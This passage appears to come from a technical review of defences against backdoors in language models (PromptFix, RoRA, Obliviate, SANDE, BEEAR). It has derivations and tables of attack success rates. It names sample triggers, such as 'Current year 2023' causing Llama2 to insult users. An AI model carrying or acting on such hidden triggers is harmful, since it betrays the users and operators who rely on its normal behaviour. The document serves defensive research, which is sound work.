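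PromptFix's search can also find something that isn't a backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a small Flan-T5 model with the trigger "Tell me seriously." They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative film reviews towards "positive". "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" 830th. A prompt trained to cancel words like "effective" would learn to ignore real praise, which may explain some of PromptFix's lost accuracy. When Li, Yang and colleagues penalized tokens that move the model's internal vectors in the same direction as genuine positive reviews, "seriously" rose to second place. PromptFix's search might benefit from a similar penalty.

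Suppressing a backdoor doesn't always require an exact copy of its trigger, though. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon models, training the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switches the output to German also suppressed one that switches it to French. Removing a backdoor that prints "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact, and backdoors that print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Training on clean text alone affected none of the backdoors. The removals that transferred tended to change the model's activations in similar ways, so a simulated trigger probably has to act through much the same part of the network as the real one. But Bouger and colleagues retrained the weights, and transfer might be weaker with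 a prompt.

### Outweighing the backdoor

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, distinguish two ways to suppress a backdoor with a small weight update. If $W_{\text{clean}}$ and $W_{\text{pois}}$ are the useful and poisoned parts of a pretrained weight matrix, the matrix after LoRA training is

$$W'=W_{\text{clean}}+W_{\text{pois}}+s\,\Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the trained update and $s$ its scale. The update can cancel $W_{\text{pois}}$, which requires finding the backdoor first. Or it can strengthen the evidence for the correct label until it outweighs the trigger. Luong and Chen study only outweighing, since the user doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

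They analyse a linear classifier. Let $x$ be the vector of a clean text and $x_t$ that of its triggered version, both of length 1. Let $c$ have a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the attacker's and zeros elsewhere, so that $c\cdot W'x_t$ is the margin by which the correct class wins. The largest singular values $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ measure the most that the pretrained matrix $W_{\text{pre}}=W_{\text{clean}}+W_{\text{pois}}$ and the update can stretch any vector. Three further numbers describe how much of that strength bears on the answer:

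$$c\cdot W_{\text{pre}}x_t=-\rho_{\text{bd}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_{\text{pre}},\qquad c\cdot\Delta W x\ge\rho_{\text{cl}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_\Delta,\qquad |c\cdot\Delta W(x_t-x)|\le\rho_{\text{tr}}\lVert c\rVert\sigma_\Delta .$$

So $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is the update's support for the correct label on clean text, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is how much of that support the trigger can disturb. (The paper writes the first condition as an upper bound, but the proof needs an equality or a lower bound.) Adding the pieces gives

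$$c\cdot W'x_t\ge\lVert c\rVert\big(s\,\rho_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma_\Delta-\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}\big),\qquad \rho_{\text{eff}}=\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}} .$$

If $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is positive, the correct class beats the attacker's whenever $s$ exceeds

$$s^*=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

For example, if $\rho_{\text{bd}}=0.5$, $\rho_{\text{eff}}=0.25$ and the pretrained matrix is 10 times as strong as the update, $s^*$ is 20. The usual scale in their BERT and RoBERTa experiments was 2, so the update would need ten times its normal weight. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so a backdoor may fail below it. Luong and Chen found that LoRA updates are far weaker than the pretrained weights in every layer they measured. But raising the scale isn't a good solution, because a very large scale also damages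 clean accuracy.

RoRA changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the pretrained weights, which forces the update to learn more of the task. It also penalizes overlap between the update and the main directions of the pretrained matrix. After training, it sets $s=\sigma_{\text{pre}}/\sigma_\Delta$ in the top three layers.

In the example, this last step gives a scale of only 10, half of what the proof requires. That is enough only if the first two steps raise $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ above $\rho_{\text{bd}}$. Luong and Chen expect those steps to bring $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ close to 1, but the overlap penalty may do less than they intend. If it includes all the directions of a square pretrained matrix, as the printed formula seems to, it only penalizes the size of the update's two factors.

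The next table gives results for SST-2, with the attacker using IMDb and the same triggers as in Zhao and colleagues' study.

| Backbone and trigger | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RoRA | Clean accuracy, LoRA | Clean accuracy, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 99.7% | 7.5% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| BERT, sentence | 100% | 10.5% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| RoBERTa, word | 99.7% | 6.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1% | 17.1% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
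| LLaMA, word | 100% | 2.3% | 95.9% | 93.7% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 11.9% | 96.1% | 94.3% |

RoRA does better than full fine-tuning in every row except the RoBERTa sentence trigger. But the RoRA figures are the best of several runs, and a user without triggered texts can't tell which run is best. The choice can matter a lot, as with LLaMA and the word trigger, where dropping 5% of the pretrained weights instead of 10% left an attack success rate of 54.1%.

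On CoLA, the grammar task, the sentence trigger still worked on 60.1% of texts with BERT and 74.9% with RoBERTa. As with full fine-tuning, bad grammar may account for much of this. The word trigger's success rate fell to about 5% on both models, which suggests that adding "mn" alone doesn't make them classify a sentence as ungrammatical. The word trigger's near-perfect success on CoLA after full fine-tuning was therefore probably due to the backdoor.

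Defences that alter the backbone also use both approaches. Chen and colleagues outweigh the backdoor by merging the poisoned model with one trained on a small clean dataset. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and poisoned models to learn what backdoors look like in the weights, then suppresses the matching parts.

### From weight updates to prefixes

Luong and Chen's threshold doesn't carry over to soft prompts, because a prompt adds no $\Delta W$ to any weight matrix. In the linear proof, a larger $s$ strengthens the update and leaves the pretrained part unchanged. A prefix instead turns an attention head's output $o$ into $(1-\alpha)o+\alpha b$, so a larger $\alpha$ weakens the contribution of the review as well as the trigger. If $b$ is the same for every text, whatever it adds to "positive" it takes from "negative", so it can't support the correct label in both classes, and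 $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ would be negative for one of them. This limit need not hold in deeper layers, but there the prompt's effect is no longer linear and no single scale controls it.

Outweighing can nevertheless work with a prefix. In *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024), the user trains adapters, LoRA or a prefix on a frozen backbone with two extra terms in the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\lambda_{\text{amp}}\sum_p\lVert W_p\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\sum_h\lVert a_h\rVert_2 .$$

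The first extra term rewards large added weights $W_p$ to increase their influence relative to the backbone. For prefix tuning, these are the weights of the auxiliary network that generates the prefix. The second term discourages concentrated attention. The vector $a_h$ contains the start token's attention to each input token in head $h$. With ten tokens, its length is 0.32 if the attention is even and 0.91 if one token gets 91% and the others 1% each. The training texts are all clean, but a model that has learned to spread its attention should also attend less to a trigger.

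Kim and colleagues used 6,000 training texts per task. They chose the strongest settings that reduced clean accuracy by no more than 2% on separate validation texts. The table shows attack success rates for prefix tuning on RoBERTa-base, with and without the defence. An attack counts as successful if any of six triggers causes an error.

| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
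| POR | 100% → 4.64% | 100% → 1.97% | 100% → 0.22% |
| NeuBA | 99.88% → 8.45% | 99.95% → 2.68% | 99.78% → 3.54% |
| BadPre | 51.32% → 4.29% | 77.24% → 1.47% | 19.38% → 1.63% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points. These results are good evidence that training a prefix can suppress an inherited backdoor without any triggered examples, real or simulated. The frozen weights still contain the backdoor, but it hardly affects the model's answers.

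The two terms work better together than either does alone. In a test with adapters, the NeuBA attack succeeded 4.8% of the time when both were used, 10.1% without the attention term and 40.5% without the weight term. Kim and colleagues also tested an attack that amplifies the backbone's weights and trains the trigger to work with less attention. Against prefix tuning, it still succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

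Obliviate was less effective against task-specific backdoors whose triggers insert no words. With prefix tuning on SST-2, a sentence-structure trigger still worked 43.0% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a word trigger. Obliviate also gave less protection when the task was answering questions about passages, where POR's triggers cut the F1 score by 56.2 points without the defence and 26.1 points with it. The weight term always rewards larger weights, so it has no natural stopping point and the user has to limit the training time.

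### Soft prompts that imitate a trigger in generative models

PromptFix needs a target label, but models that write free text don't have one. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the unwanted response instead. Its method, SANDE, assumes that someone has seen at least the start of this response. In the paper's main test, the trigger "Current year 2023" made Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B begin their answers with an insult.

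SANDE first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, the "parrot prompt", to produce the insult. It then freezes the parrot prompt and retrains the model to answer normally when that prompt is present. With $r$ for the unwanted response and $y$ for the normal answer, the two steps are

$$\min_p\,-\sum\log P_\theta(r\mid p\oplus x),\qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_\theta\,-\sum\log P_\theta(y\mid p\oplus x).$$

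PromptFix trains one prompt to cancel another, while SANDE discards its prompt at the end and keeps the changed weights. With 10,000 examples from the dataset that the attacker had poisoned, SANDE reduced the real trigger's success rate from almost 100% to at most 0.34%. When only the first token of the insult produced by the trigger was known, the rate still fell to 0.13% or less. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 94.9% or higher. SANDE lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.2 to 2.8 points, or by up to 4.5 points when only the first token was known.

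SANDE's parrot prompt didn't contain the real trigger, but training the model to ignore it removed the real backdoor too. This is encouraging for other defenses that simulate triggers, though SANDE had the advantage that the backdoor's output was already known.

*BEEAR* (2024) relaxes this requirement. The user specifies some unwanted behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests, without having seen what the backdoor does. The method searches for a single shift in the model's internal vectors that produces such behaviour across many inputs, then fine-tunes the model to respond safely despite the shift. It relies on triggers moving those vectors in a fairly uniform direction, much as a target vector does in BERT. It could miss a backdoor that produces behaviour the user hadn't thought of.

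### Data, weights and reuse

| Method | Data in the tests | What training changes | What the user must know about the attack | Reuse of the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFix | From 2 labelled examples | Soft prompt | Nothing, but it has to guess the target label | Unchanged; one repairing prompt per task |
| Obliviate | 6,000 labelled texts per task | Adapter, LoRA or prefix | Nothing | Unchanged; one protected module per task |
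| RoRA | The task's clean training set | LoRA update | Nothing | Unchanged if the update stays separate |
| SANDE | 10,000 clean question-and-answer pairs | The model's weights | At least the start of the unwanted response | One repaired model for all tasks |
| BEEAR | A small set of unwanted behaviours | The model's weights | The kind of behaviour to look for | One repaired model for all tasks |

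Obliviate has the best results against task-agnostic backdoors when the user has thousands of labelled texts and a frozen classifier. PromptFix is the only one of the five methods designed for a handful of examples, but its accuracy is unreliable with so few. With 20 examples per class, it had 81.5% accuracy and a 6.8% attack success rate on ten TrojAI models.

Methods that keep the backbone frozen protect only the tasks the user trains them for. The backdoor still works when anyone runs the same backbone with an ordinary prompt. SANDE and BEEAR instead change the shared weights, which benefits everyone who uses the repaired copy, but any loss of ability also affects every task.
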